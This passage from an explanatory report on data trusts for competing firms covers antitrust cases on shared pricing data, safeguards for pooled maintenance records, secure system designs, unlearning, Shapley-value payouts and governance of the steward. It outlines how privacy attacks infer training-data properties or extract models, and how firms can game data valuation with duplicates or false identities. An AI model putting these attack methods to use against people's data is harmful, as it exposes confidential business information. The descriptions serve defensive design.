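Lee Hepner of the American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns for tougher antitrust enforcement, called the RealPage settlement a "sham" because firms can also fix prices using public data. RealPage said the terms "bless the legality" of changes it had already made or planned, according to Common Dreams. The government was still defending the deal in court in May 2026 (Perlman, 2026, *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns*). In its proposed judgment for Willow Bridge, filed that July, the Justice Department referred to the RealPage judgment as "entered", which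 suggests the court had approved it by then.

Federated learning would probably not have resolved the government's objection to the software, because the model would still have learned from rivals' current data and then recommended prices to all of them. The objection did not depend on landlords seeing each other's leases. The 12 months is also not a general safe harbour, because the Justice Department based the terms on the facts of rental housing and says that other industries need their own analysis.

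### Agri Stats: an intermediary with detailed reports

Agri Stats, an Indiana data and consulting company, worked more like a data steward. It took figures on prices, output and costs from meat processors' accounting systems, standardised them and sent the processors detailed reports. The Justice Department sued it in September 2023, alleging that the reports had helped chicken, pork and turkey producers raise prices and coordinate output.

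Agri Stats replied that no empirical evidence showed market-wide price rises or output cuts. It also argued that its reports disclosed no actual prices or production volumes and resembled ordinary benchmarking studies, which can make firms more efficient. The court refused to dismiss the case on these grounds before trial. According to WilmerHale's *DOJ, States Reach Significant Settlement in Agri Stats Information Sharing Antitrust Litigation* (2026), the trial would have been the first in decades in which federal antitrust enforcers focused on information exchange.

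The parties settled on 7 May 2026 instead, subject to the court's approval. According to the Justice Department, Agri Stats must stop providing sales reports and non-public prices, and stop reporting production, cost and labour data for individual companies or plants. It must also accept limits on how recent its information can be, and offer most of what it distributes to American meat buyers on reasonable terms. Agri Stats and the processors had previously refused to share the information with restaurants and grocery stores. A subsidiary can keep publishing its price reports, which are less detailed and available to everyone.

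Private lawsuits have continued. In August 2026 consumers asked a court to approve a separate settlement that would remove competitor-specific prices and some rankings from Agri Stats' reports (Martin, 2026, *Agri Stats Settlement Targets Poultry Market Reforms*). In October a judge allowed some turkey buyers to take claims against Tyson and another company to trial (Law360, *Tyson Must Face Turkey Buyers' Claims In Price-Fixing Suit*).

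The government settled with both RealPage and Agri Stats, so neither case produced a final ruling on when pooling competitors' data is illegal. But the cases show that an independent intermediary offers little protection if it gives rivals detailed, current information about each other's business.

### Failure records and order books

Suppose A, B and C also considered pooling their order books to train a model that recommends what to charge.

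| Test | Failure records for a maintenance model | Order books for a pricing model |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | How machines wear and fail | Customers, prices and delivery dates |
| Age | Old failures are still useful | Old orders are a poor guide to current prices |
| Company identity | Mostly unnecessary | Useful for predicting a rival's quote |
| What the model recommends | When to service a machine | What to charge |
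| Likely effect on customers | Lower costs and fewer late deliveries | Possibly higher prices |

The maintenance model is much safer, but the records behind it can still reveal commercially sensitive information. Timestamped vibration readings show when a machine was running. A could use a few months of these readings to work out that B's factory was running around the clock, or that C had cut a shift. It could then infer how much spare capacity each rival had, which would be useful to know before bidding. Repair costs could also reveal part of a rival's cost structure.

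The pricing model would be hard to make lawful. The Commission suggests that historical data should be several times older than the average contract length, so if the firms' contracts last two years on average, they might have to wait six years or more. By then the orders would be of little use for setting prices. Hiding the order books from the participants would not help much either, since the model could still lead all three firms to quote higher prices.

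### Safeguards and what they cost

The steward should start by collecting only what the maintenance model needs. It can leave out customers, order numbers and repair costs with almost no loss. It can also replace calendar dates with the number of running hours since the last service, which hides how busy the factory was. The model would then miss faults that follow the seasons, unless the steward kept the temperature readings.

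Delaying the data reduces accuracy more. If the firms' 1,200 records built up evenly over five years and the steward excludes the latest year, 960 records remain. By the earlier formula, the avoidable error rises from about 11.5 percentage points to 12.9. A could also train its copy of the model on its own 80 most recent records, lowering the figure to about 12.4. But if all three firms bought a new type of machine, the shared model would have no training data on that machine's faults for a year. The steward may decide that purely technical records don't need such a long delay.

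Aggregation would ruin the training data, because a model cannot learn from a monthly average which vibrations precede a breakdown. The steward can instead keep the individual records to itself. The Commission recommends that participants in a data pool see only their own data and the final aggregated results, and suggests that a trustee bound by strict confidentiality could manage the pool. A trained model might count as an aggregated result, but not if users can extract individual records from it. With so few participants, published averages can also reveal a competitor's figures. A can subtract its own breakdowns from the total to get the combined figure for B and C, and if A already knows B's figure, it can work out C's.

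A ban on using rivals' data at runtime, like the one in the RealPage settlement, would barely reduce the model's usefulness here, because the trained model needs only A's own sensor readings to predict a breakdown at A.

Meetings are another risk, since engineers who compare faults may end up discussing production plans. The steward can set an agenda, keep minutes and bring a competition lawyer. It can also let only a "clean team" see the data, a small group of employees who have no role in commercial decisions and are bound to secrecy. This may prevent the engineers who know the machines best from helping to interpret the data, if they also advise on bids or capacity.

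Admitting D on fair terms would reduce the risk of unlawfully shutting out a competitor, and it is the only safeguard here that could also improve the model. If D brought 400 comparable records, the avoidable error would fall from 11.5 points to 10. But D would get the model too, and A might decide that the small improvement is not worth strengthening a rival.

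## System designs: how a steward holds data and lets others use it

Most of these safeguards work only if the steward builds them into its computer systems. For example, A's promise not to look at B's records is more reliable when A has no technical means of doing so.

*Data trustees*, a page by the German software research institute Fraunhofer ISST, lists four basic functions of a trustee: storing data, brokering exchanges, combining data from several sources and controlling access. Kurrle, Hoffmann and Weber (2026) interviewed twelve experts for *What Does a Data Trustee Actually Do?* and identified 49 narrower functions.

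### From deposit to deletion

A, B and C each remove the commercial details that the model does not need, then upload their own 400 failure records with the sensor readings that preceded each failure. The steward confirms that each upload came from the right firm and arrived intact. To check that a file is intact, it can compare hashes, which are short codes calculated from the file that change if anyone alters a single reading.

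Mano, Sugiyama and Hayashi (2026), in *Institutionalizing Trust in Data Exchange*, set out four things to verify about data: who the parties are, whether anyone has altered the data, what the user may do with it, and what has happened to it. They propose a Japanese certification body that would check all four without storing the data, but they stress that no certificate can show that the contents are true. If A's temperature sensor reads five degrees too high, the file can be authentic and still wrong, so the steward also needs calibration records.

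The steward then checks the contents. It might require that temperatures lie between −20 and 150 °C and that every failure has a cause code. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a program called Great Expectations that applies such rules to each new batch and documents the results. Checking personal fields needs a lawful basis, even if the check only tests whether they are complete, so it is safer to remove the technicians' names before this step.

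When a record fails a check, the steward should return it to the firm that supplied it. Only A's engineers, for example, know whether 900 °C was a typing error. The steward should also apply the same rules to all three firms. If it rejected 100 of C's records but accepted similar ones from A, the model would probably work less well on C's machines.

Putting the records into a common format can take the most work. *Datentreuhänder als Schlüssel zum Datenteilen* (Kreutzer, Heimer and colleagues, 2025), a three-year study of German pilot projects, found that making formats and systems compatible took more resources than any other technical requirement, even in fields that had their own data standards. C filed all its spindle faults under one code, so its engineers may have to reread the repair notes and assign new codes. A can reduce its second-by-second temperatures to B's one-minute intervals,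 but B cannot recover readings it never took. Kreutzer and colleagues suggest involving machine makers early, because the makers decide which data connections their machines have.

The steward also documents what it changed and which machines or conditions the data does not cover. Software can enforce some terms of use, for example by refusing any query that would return fewer than ten records. Other terms, such as the ban on trying to identify a factory, depend on contracts and penalties.

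An engineer at B who wants to use the data applies to the steward, giving a name, an employer and a purpose. The steward checks these against the terms and issues a login or a digital key. Depending on the design, the engineer may then download a copy, work on the steward's computers, or submit a question and receive only the answer.

The steward logs every request and, where it can, every use, so that audits are possible. If B works on its own computers, the steward sees only what B reports. Kreutzer and colleagues suggest that users keep logs and hand them over on request, so that the steward can check them against the agreement. But a firm could leave its misuse of the data out of its log, so the steward would also need a right to inspect.

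When the agreement ends, users must securely delete their copies, a duty that *Trust and Reputation in Data Sharing* (2025) includes in the life cycle of shared data. The steward must delete its own copies too, including backups. But deleting A's records does not remove their influence on a model already trained on them. To remove it, the steward would have to retrain the model on the other 800 records, which by the earlier formula would raise the avoidable error from 11.5 percentage points to about 14.

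### Storing the data or leaving it with its owners

*PrivTru* (Gehring and Tschorsch, 2025) describes two basic designs. A steward can store everyone's data and answer queries from its own database, or it can run an exchange, which leaves the data with its owners and holds only the layout of their tables. To answer a query, the exchange requests part of the answer from each owner, combines the parts and passes on the result.

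Gehring and Tschorsch prefer the exchange for privacy because the data stays in separate places and owners can trim or aggregate what they send for each query. They concede that an observer watching traffic who sees the exchange contact only one owner learns whose data the query concerns. Some anonymisation methods also work well only when all the records are in one place.

Competitors have a further reason to hesitate, because part of A's question reaches B in an exchange. If A asks about failures of a spindle it does not own, B may guess that A plans to buy one.

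PrivTru is a method for splitting a query so that each owner reveals as little as possible to the exchange. Suppose a university researcher suspects that some early spindle failures are due to bad bearings. A has a table of 400 failures with 23 columns, including the machine's serial number, its running hours and its temperature. M, the machine-tool maker, has a table of serial numbers, bearing batches and bearing suppliers. The researcher asks for the running hours and bearing batch of every machine that failed within 2,000 hours and either ran hotter than 80 °C or had bearings from a particular supplier. PrivTru would divide the work as follows:

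- A can test the 2,000-hour condition alone, so it discards the later failures before sending anything.
- The "either/or" condition involves both tables. A sends a yes or no for each temperature instead of the temperature itself, and M does the same for each supplier.
- The exchange has to match the two tables, so both owners send the actual serial numbers.
- A adds the running hours and M adds the bearing batches, because the researcher asked for them.

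If 60 of A's failures happened within 2,000 hours, A sends 60 rows of three columns. That is 180 values, compared with 9,200 if the exchange had requested the whole table.

Gehring and Tschorsch prove that this division is the best possible of its kind. They consider the probability *p* that the exchange would assign to an owner's true table after seeing the reply. The distance between what the exchange knows and full knowledge is then

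D = log(1/p)

If the exchange could work out A's whole table, *p* would be 1 and D would be zero. The harder the table is to guess, the larger D becomes. For any query, PrivTru's way of splitting it into such requests leaves at least as large a D as any other split that gives the right answer, whatever the exchange knew beforehand. Gehring and Tschorsch prove this mathematically but report no experiment, so there are no measurements of PrivTru's speed or of how much it conceals in practice.

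Even the smallest possible leak can be large. In the example, no condition lets M discard any rows, so M must send the serial number and bearing batch of every machine in its table, including those it sold to B and C. The proof also covers only what the exchange learns from a single query. The researcher could learn more from many queries, and PrivTru does not specify who may run which queries.

PrivTru offers little for training a model. If a model learns from every vibration reading, the smallest sufficient reply is all of the readings. PrivTru also handles only tables, and its queries can match A's rows with M's but cannot stack A's rows on top of B's, which pooling requires. The exchange would have to send the same query to each firm and stack the results itself.

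### Open data, shared data and shared results

Where the steward keeps the data is a separate choice from what users receive. Kreutzer and colleagues distinguish three levels of access.

Anyone can access open data, sometimes after ticking a box to accept the terms. Open access suits data with no personal details or trade secrets, so it does not suit the failure records.

With shared data, selected users can see the raw records. Most of the German pilots chose the simplest version, in which the data trustee checks who the users are but not what they do with the data. One pilot, in which companies exchange reports of cyberattacks, discussed stricter control because a hacker who broke into a member company could read the reports. Under stricter control, the trustee would have to approve each person, department and application, but someone could still copy the reports by filming the screen.

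The steward can keep the data in a secure processing environment, a controlled computer system where users can run approved analysis or training but cannot copy the data out. Germany's research data centres, for example, let researchers work with official statistics on site or through a remote login, but not download the data.

When the steward shares only results, users send a question and get an answer. If the data owners do the analysis, they learn the question. The steward can keep the question from them by doing the analysis itself, which Kreutzer and colleagues recommend when users and owners may be competitors.

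One of the pilots assigns freight orders to hauliers. It could distribute them with less harm to the environment if it had data on how busy each haulier is. The hauliers are reluctant to share this, because a customer who knew that a haulier was short of work could push down its price. Kreutzer and colleagues propose that only the trustee see the figures and use them to assign the orders. The same arrangement could stop B from working out A's spare capacity from A's sensor readings, but B would still gain from the finished model.

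Kreutzer and colleagues think this level has the most room to grow because a trustee can reuse one kind of analysis in many similar cases, but they also consider it technically immature.

### Data Station: sending the program to the data

If the steward computes the results on an ordinary server, its staff and its cloud provider may be able to read every record. *Data Station* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) describes a "data escrow", a system designed to prevent this. Owners upload encrypted data, and users send programs to run on it instead of receiving copies.

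An owner grants permission through a policy that names a user, a program and a piece of data. A might allow B to run the maintenance training program on A's failure records, and nothing else. Owners can choose how the system treats data that no policy covers. In "sealed" mode, no program can touch the data and other users cannot tell that it exists. In "enclave" mode, programs can use the data, but their output stays inside the system until the owner agrees to release it. Data is "open" to a user once a policy gives that user access.

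Suppose all three firms choose enclave mode and B starts the training program. Data Station runs the program in an isolated space that contains only the permitted files, and records which files the program opens. The finished model goes into a staging area. A and C can see that B asked for it and which program produced it, and either can refuse to release it. A log records every request, permission check and release. Owners can read the entries about their own data, but an outside auditor can read the log only if every participant signs an agreement.

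To keep the data from whoever operates the server, Data Station uses a feature of AMD processors that encrypts everything in memory. The processor also issues a report on the software it is running, so before A sends its encryption key, it can check that nobody has swapped in a different version. The server holds the keys only in encrypted memory and loses them if it restarts. Work cannot resume until every participant has sent its key again, so a firm in dispute with the others could stop the system by withholding its key.

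Xia and colleagues tested Data Station with eight simulated participants and three tasks. In the largest task, detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays, each participant held 3,810 images. Data Station finished training in about 4 hours on one machine, while federated learning took about 11 hours on nine machines to reach similar accuracy. On a much simpler task, predicting people's income, one of the two federated systems did about as well as Data Station. Encryption added very little time. Finding out which data a program was allowed to use took about 12 seconds with half a million policies in place.

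These results may not carry over to A, B and C. The test gave each participant a random sample of the same data, which suits federated learning. Federated learning would probably do worse with three factories whose machines differ. On the other hand, Data Station could not use graphics processors, the chips on which developers train most large models. Federated learning can, which could eliminate Data Station's lead.

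Participants still have to trust the server's operating system and AMD's hardware and firmware, and any flaw in AMD's encryption is also a flaw in Data Station. Participants must also understand the programs they approve, because if a model has memorised A's records and A agrees to its release, those records are released with it. An attacker who got into the server could damage the encrypted files without being able to read them.

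Users give something up too, because they have to hand over their programs. *Enabling Personal Dataflow Sovereignty via Bolt-on Data Escrow* (2024), which applies the same idea to individuals' personal data, acknowledges that companies may be unable to hand over an algorithm that is a trade secret.

Data Station is not a data trust by itself, because it enforces decisions that the data owners still make. The firms could authorise an independent steward to write the policies for them, so that no single firm could block a release out of rivalry. In the test, participants could query the shared model but could not take a copy of it. A steward that ran the model this way could cut off a firm that broke the terms, which would be impossible if the firm had its own copy.

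### What federated learning leaves for the steward to do

A steward can act as the coordinator in federated learning. In each round of training, it averages the versions of the model that the firms send back, usually giving each firm a weight in proportion to its number of records, *n*:

new value = (n_A × w_A + n_B × w_B + n_C × w_C) / (n_A + n_B + n_C)

Here *w* is the value each firm gets for one of the model's internal numbers after training. If the three firms return 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 and have 400 records each, the new value is 0.5. If A had 2,000 records instead, the new value would be about 0.33, closer to A's 0.2.

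The steward no longer has to store, protect or delete the records. But Xia and colleagues point out that the versions the firms send back can reveal some of the data they were trained on. Firms can reduce this risk by masking their numbers. Firms A and B agree on a random number, which A adds to its value and B subtracts from its own. The total stays the same, but the steward cannot read either value.

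The steward still does much of its other work, and some of it gets harder. The firms still need a common format, but the steward cannot see the records to check them, so it has to send out its quality rules and rely on each firm to report honestly. It also has to deal with firms that drop out during training because of software bugs, power cuts or internet problems. *Revealing the influence of participant failures on model quality* (2026) notes that such dropouts have received little attention in federated learning between companies. With so few participants, each holds a large share of the data, so if C left for good, the training data would shrink by a third.

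For *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025) interviewed 21 people who had worked on federated learning between organisations. Projects most often failed while participants were negotiating costs, privacy and incentives. To build trust, interviewees suggested a central coordinator and legal contracts, which are much of what a steward provides. Few saw the volume of communication between sites as a major problem, although it is a leading topic in the field's 200 most cited papers. Only four of the 21 came from organisations that own the data, while ten worked for platform developers and seven were researchers, so the interviews are weaker evidence of what data owners fear.

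Federated learning also makes it harder to limit who gets the model. In the usual design, every firm that helps with training receives a copy in each round. Federated learning protects A's records better than a central store does, but it normally gives B the model. The firms need to decide whether B should have it before they choose a design.

The table assumes that each design works as intended until the breach.

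| Design | Who can see raw data | Who can see the model | What a breach at the steward exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steward stores data and sends out copies | The steward and all approved users | Whoever trains one on a copy, and anyone they give it to | All the records |
| Steward stores data and users work in a secure processing environment | The steward, and approved users while logged in | The steward, and users it allows to see or export the model | All the records and any models kept there |
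| Steward stores data and shares only results | The steward | The steward, unless it releases the model | All the records, the users' questions and any models |
| Exchange that stores nothing (PrivTru) | Each owner sees its own; the exchange sees the parts that a query needs | Whoever trains one on the answers | Table layouts, and any queries and replies passing through |
| Data escrow (Data Station) | Each owner sees its own, as do users to whom it opens the data | Users whom the owners permit | Encrypted files, unless the attacker also defeats the processor's protection |
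| Federated learning | Each owner sees its own | Every firm that takes part in training, and usually the steward | The model, and unmasked updates that may reveal some records |

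## Decisions participants must settle before training a model together

A steward can keep each firm's records in a separate folder and delete the folder when the firm leaves, but the records can't be separated this way inside a trained model. Training turns all 1,200 failure records into one set of numbers, the model's weights, and a single record can slightly change every number. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) note in *FlexOlmo* that the usual way of training language models has no mechanism for tracking or controlling how particular data affect the weights. Developers therefore have to decide once, before training, whose data to include.

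A model is also easy to copy, and a copy works without the records used to train it. Even someone who can only send the model questions can train an imitation on its answers. *Secure Confidential Business Information When Sharing Machine Learning Models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2016 demonstration in which researchers accurately recovered the weights of simple models from the models' confidence scores. The first such attack on neural networks needed high-quality data for its queries, but later versions need no data, according to *SoK* (2025), a review of attacks on models.

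Models can memorise some of their training records. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates that language models memorise between 0.1 and 10 per cent of their training sequences, depending on the model and how memorisation is measured. Shi and colleagues gave models the first 32 tokens (words or parts of words) of each of 10,000 mathematical documents and had them try ten times to continue each one. A model trained on the documents reproduced 1.6 per cent of them almost exactly. A model that had never seen them reproduced 0.1 per cent, apparently because some openings have only one natural continuation. At 1.6 per cent, about six of A's 400 records would leak. But a maintenance model that outputs only the probability of a breakdown is much less able to repeat its training data.

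Finally, it is hard to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model. Developers can retrain the model without that data, but *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes doing so after every request as impractical for deep models. This is less of a problem for A, B and C, since retraining a small model on about a thousand records might take minutes.

### Who may join, and for what purpose

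The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how communities manage shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. Garrido-Merchán applies Ostrom's principles to AI. These include clear rules about who belongs and a match between what members take out and what they put in.

The firms could require unanimous consent for new members, but then A could keep out D, which carries a risk under competition law. They could admit anyone who pays, but a firm might then contribute 20 poor records and receive the model. One remedy Kuo and colleagues list is to require similar amounts of training data from everyone. That is simple to check, but if A had 2,000 records and the others 400 each, the rule would either exclude B and C or leave 1,600 of A's records unused. A minimum contribution, which the steward checks for quality, seems better suited to firms of different sizes.

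The firms also have to agree on what members may do with the model. Paprica and colleagues require a data trust to have adaptable governance and a stated purpose beyond sharing data. A list of permitted uses gives A the most control, but every new use needs a decision. A list of forbidden uses is more flexible but will miss uses nobody foresaw. For example, B might train the model further to estimate how heavily its rivals load their machines.

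Paprica and colleagues would also make every user complete training and sign an agreement with penalties. Their example is UK Biobank, a large health database that can cut off a whole institution's researchers and inform their funders. A, B and C could adopt a similar penalty, but cutting off B would achieve little if B already had its own copy of the model.

### Weights or answers

The contract should state who owns the model, because the law may not settle it. It is unclear whether copyright protects a model's weights, since a training program sets them rather than a person. If copyright did apply and the firms owned it jointly, under UK law each would need the others' consent to license the model, so any of them could block a sale. It is simpler for the steward to hold all the rights and license the model to the firms. The licence should also cover improved versions, including whether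 the other firms can use a model that one firm has trained further on its newest records.

A firm that receives the weights can run the model inside its own factory, even if the steward's servers fail, but the steward can no longer cut off the firm's access. If the steward gives firms only the model's answers, it keeps that control, but it has to run a service day and night and sees every reading the firms send. Xia and colleagues suggest that chemical engineering organisations would accept this second arrangement. These organisations may be willing to pool expensive simulation data and share a joint model's predictions, but they do not want others to see the data itself.

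A model's answers can still reveal facts about the training data as a whole, such as the share of a bank's borrowers who default. In the attack Yang and colleagues describe, the attacker trains many practice models on datasets with different default rates and records how each one answers a fixed list of questions. The attacker then trains another model to estimate the default rate from those answers, puts the same questions to the bank's model, and uses its answers to estimate the bank's default rate.

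Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, tested a simpler attack. They trained language models on conversations between patients and doctors in which 30, 50 or 70 per cent of the patients were women. They had each model write 2,000 conversations from each of three opening lines, then counted the female patients to estimate their share of the training data. When Meta's Llama 3 had learned to write both sides of the conversation, the average error was about one percentage point. When it had learned to write only the doctor's replies, the average error was between about 6 and 24 points.

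*How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) argues that facts this general can hardly expose individuals, except perhaps in federated learning when one participant's data covers only a few people. This may reassure most technicians, but competitors want general facts. B would like to know what share of its rivals' failures come from overloaded spindles, and it can estimate this by taking an estimate for the whole pool and subtracting its own records. Masking the firms' updates in federated learning may not prevent this, because the attacker can study the finished model. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026) lists one attack of this kind that can succeed despite masking.

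The defences have drawbacks too. Adding noise during training makes the model less accurate. The steward could leave out some records so that the proportions in the data match figures that are already public, but the firms have few records to spare. Yang and colleagues instead train the model against a simulated attacker that adapts to each change in the defence. The steward could also limit the number of queries, but Huang and colleagues needed only 500 generated conversations to bring the average error below two points. A single machine that sends one reading a minute queries the model 1,440 times a day, so a limit low enough to stop an attacker might also stop B from using the model properly.

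### When a participant leaves

Suppose C leaves after two years and wants its data out of the model. The simplest rule is for the steward to exclude C's records from future models but keep using the current one. This protects A and B, which have come to depend on the model, but a firm may hesitate to join if it can never take back its contribution.

Retraining without C's records removes their influence completely but leaves A and B with a less accurate model. To save computing time, *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* (2026) describes methods that divide the data into parts, so that a deletion requires retraining only a small piece of the model. This would work well if one technician asked for a few log entries to be deleted, but less well if a whole firm left. If each part contains one firm's records, each piece of the model is trained on only 400 records, and combining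 the pieces' predictions recovers only some of the benefit of pooling. If each part mixes all three firms' records, C's exit requires retraining every piece.

Shi and colleagues' system, FlexOlmo, avoids retraining in another way. Each data owner starts from the same public language model, leaves it unchanged and trains an extra module on its own data. A router chooses which modules to use for each piece of text. Deleting C's module removes everything the system learned from C. In a test with four datasets, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8 across 24 tasks, compared with 36.9 for the public model alone. A model trained on all the data together, with about twice as much computing, scored 51.5.

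That test used stand-ins for private datasets, and the three manufacturers may have no public model of spindle vibrations to start from. *MetaMoE* (2026) also points out that FlexOlmo's router reveals the average of each owner's private data in numerical form.

Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing weights to resemble those of a model retrained from scratch without C. For example, the steward could train the model in reverse on C's records, making its predictions about them worse. *Towards Lifecycle Unlearning Commitment Management* (2025) reports that such methods often cannot control how completely they remove a record, so someone has to measure the result. *Correlation-Guided Fast Machine Unlearning via Hessian Analysis* (2026) adds that the mathematical guarantees rely heavily on impractical assumptions. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025), however, offers a formal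 guarantee by adding noise while training further on the remaining data.

If the firms choose this option, their contract should specify how to test whether it worked. *Position* (2026), a paper about misuse of the term "machine unlearning", stresses that changing a model's outputs is not the same as removing the data's influence. The proper comparison is with a model retrained without that data. The firms could train that model cheaply, so they might as well use it instead.

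C's exit can also expose the firms that stay. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a median. Suppose A has 4 breakdowns per machine, B has 6 and C has 9, and the steward publishes the median, 6. If the steward's rule for two values is to publish the lower one, it publishes 4 after C leaves. C then knows both rivals' figures, though not which belongs to whom, and it could not have learned the 4 by staying.

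Cohen and colleagues also prove that, for one specially constructed task, someone who controls a few records can reconstruct almost the whole dataset by having those records deleted one at a time. The attack works even if the steward retrains the model perfectly after each deletion. A maintenance model might leak far less. The steward can still reduce the risk by cutting off C's access before releasing the new model and by refusing repeated partial withdrawals. A and B could still learn something about C by comparing the old and new models.

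Withdrawing is easier before the model is released. In *FPLIER* (2026), a federated method for analysing gene activity, each participant can test whether an attacker could tell that its records were in the training data. A participant that finds too much leakage can block the release and leave. Rivals need to agree in advance on how much leakage is acceptable, or one could cite leakage to keep a good model from another.

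If B already has the weights, none of these remedies removes C's influence from B's copy. The contract can require B to delete it, but C couldn't be sure that B had. A firm that cares most about being able to leave should insist on an answers-only model.

### Dividing the benefits by Shapley value

If outsiders pay for the model, the firms need a way to divide the money. They could pay for each record, but then 400 records that repeat what the model already knows would earn as much as 400 that teach it something new. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, pays for improvement instead. It considers every order in which the firms could join and credits each firm with the average improvement it makes on joining:

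share of firm i = average over all orders of [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here S is the group of firms that joined before i, and v(S) is the gain from a model trained on that group's data.

In a new example, firms A and B have similar machines, while C's are different. The gain is the number of extra breakdowns, out of every hundred, that a model predicts compared with the firms' current methods. The gain is 20 with either A's or B's data alone, and 10 with C's alone. It is 22 with A and B together, 30 with C and either A or B, and 32 with all three.

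| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 20 | 2 | 10 |
| A, C, B | 20 | 2 | 10 |
| B, A, C | 2 | 20 | 10 |
| B, C, A | 2 | 20 | 10 |
| C, A, B | 20 | 2 | 10 |
| C, B, A | 2 | 20 | 10 |
| **Average** | **11** | **11** | **10** |

In the first row, A brings the gain to 20, B raises it to 22 and C raises it to 32. The shares add up to 32, so if licence fees came to €320,000, A and B would each receive €110,000 and C €100,000.

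A and B each contribute 20 alone but only 22 together, because 18 of their combined 40 is overlap. Whichever joins first gets credit for the overlap. Each joins first in half of the orders, so each loses an average of 9 from its 20 and is credited with 11. C's data is half as useful as A's on its own, but C gets nearly as much credit because nobody else can supply what it adds.

A simpler method, leave-one-out, pays each firm only the value the group would lose without it. A and B would get 2 each and C would get 10, leaving 18 of the 32 unassigned. *Do Data Valuations Make Good Data Prices?* (2025) notes that leave-one-out pays less than Shapley when contributions are similar and more when they are complementary.

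According to *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025), the Shapley value is the only method that meets four conditions. It divides the whole gain, and it gives equal shares to data with equal effects. Data that always adds the same amount, like C's, earns that amount. If the firms add two measures of gain together, each firm's share of the total equals the sum of its shares under the two measures.

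The Shapley value meets these conditions but still has drawbacks for rivals. Without B, A's share would rise from 11 to 20 while the total gain fell only from 32 to 30, so A has a reason to keep out a firm with similar data. The method also ignores what a firm loses when its competitors improve. C could earn €100,000 in fees but lose more than that in orders to A.

The firms must also agree on the test. *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts* (2026) finds that noise in the test data or a different mix of difficult cases can change the shares. If most of the test machines resembled C's, C would probably earn more.

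**Computation.** To value each firm's data exactly, the steward has to train a model for every possible group of firms, which means seven models for three firms, 1,023 for ten and over a million for twenty. Calculating exact values for individual records would be impossible. *Fast-DataShapley* (2025) describes the usual shortcut, which samples random orders and stops when further data adds almost nothing. The method in *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) tracks contributions while the model trains, so it needs no retraining. With only three firms, the steward can train all seven models.

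**Duplicates and false identities.** Suppose A enters its records a second time through a subsidiary. The copy adds nothing to the model, but A and the subsidiary get 7 each and B gets 8, so A's total rises from 11 to 14 at B's expense. *Rethinking Data Value* (2025) proposes valuing data in the order people produced it, which gives later copies nothing. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) describes a method that groups identical or very similar records before valuing them. In the paper's tests on artificial data, a contributor who cheated with duplicates received 1.74 times the honest payment under the ordinary method and 0.96 times with grouping.

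Grouping does not help if a firm divides its data between subsidiaries without copying any. In an example from Burnat and Davidson, a model needs the data of two firms, so each gets half. If one firm splits its data into two essential parts, its total rises to two-thirds. They prove that no method can both apply the Shapley value exactly to reported identities and always resist false ones. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by valuing each record individually and adding up the values of a firm's records, so the way firms group their data makes no difference. A steward that deals with three known manufacturers can also check who owns whom.

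**False data during valuation.** In federated learning, firms supply their own data each time the steward trains a model to calculate each firm's share. Zheng and colleagues found that a firm could use improved data when a high score would raise its share and spoiled data when a high score would lower it. In their experiments, this increased a cheating firm's Shapley value by up to 210 per cent. They propose Truth-Shapley, which is designed to make honesty the best strategy. A steward that stores the data itself can prevent this cheating by using the same copy every time, but it could not tell whether a firm had held back its best records from the start.

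### Who pays for bad data

If participant A's temperature sensor reads too high, the model may learn that hot spindles are safe. Participant B might then lose €200,000 when a spindle fails without warning. To claim the money from A, B would have to show that A's records caused the missed warning, which is difficult when the model combines everyone's data. If the steward keeps a copy of each contribution, it can retrain the model several times without A's records and see whether the new versions predict the failure.

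A might decide that contributing was too risky if it were liable for the full loss, but it would have less reason to check its sensors if it were never liable. The firms could compromise by requiring reasonable care and capping a careless contributor's liability, perhaps at its yearly income from the trust. The steward would be liable for failing to carry out any checks it had promised. B would still be responsible for ordinary maintenance, since no model predicts every breakdown.

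The cap should not cover deliberate harm. Yang and colleagues cite an attack in which a participant adds corrupted records during joint training to help it infer confidential facts about the others' data. Ostrom's principles, as Garrido-Merchán presents them, include sanctions proportionate to the offence. A first careless error might lead to a warning and a request to correct the records, while a deliberate attack could justify expulsion.

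### Overruling or replacing the steward

A firm may be able to sue the steward, but a court case could take years, and the steward might plan to release a model next week. Ostrom's principles include quick, cheap ways to resolve disputes, monitors who answer to the members, and a say in rule changes for those affected. To apply these principles, A, B and C could require the steward to give written reasons for each major decision and wait 14 days before acting on it. During that time, any firm could appeal to an independent engineer or lawyer whom all three had approved in advance.

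The firms should limit which of the steward's decisions they can overrule by vote. If a majority could reverse any decision, B and C could order the steward to hand over A's records. The firms might vote on the budget and the trust's general purpose but leave access decisions to the steward, subject to appeal. Changing the basic protections for each firm's data would require unanimous consent.

Participants must also decide how the steward can be dismissed. If two firms can dismiss it at any time, it will find it hard to refuse them, but if nobody can, it has little reason to listen. The contract could allow dismissal only for listed reasons, such as a serious security failure, and have an outsider decide whether the reason is genuine. A fixed term of, say, three years would let the firms replace a steward that is honest but ineffective, though a steward near the end of its term might favour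 whoever controls the renewal.

The firms must also be able to carry on without the old steward. If it alone holds the encryption keys or knows how it cleaned the data, it can make itself almost impossible to replace. It should therefore deposit the keys, the model weights and up-to-date documentation with a third party, which would release them only to a properly appointed successor.

### When the trust closes

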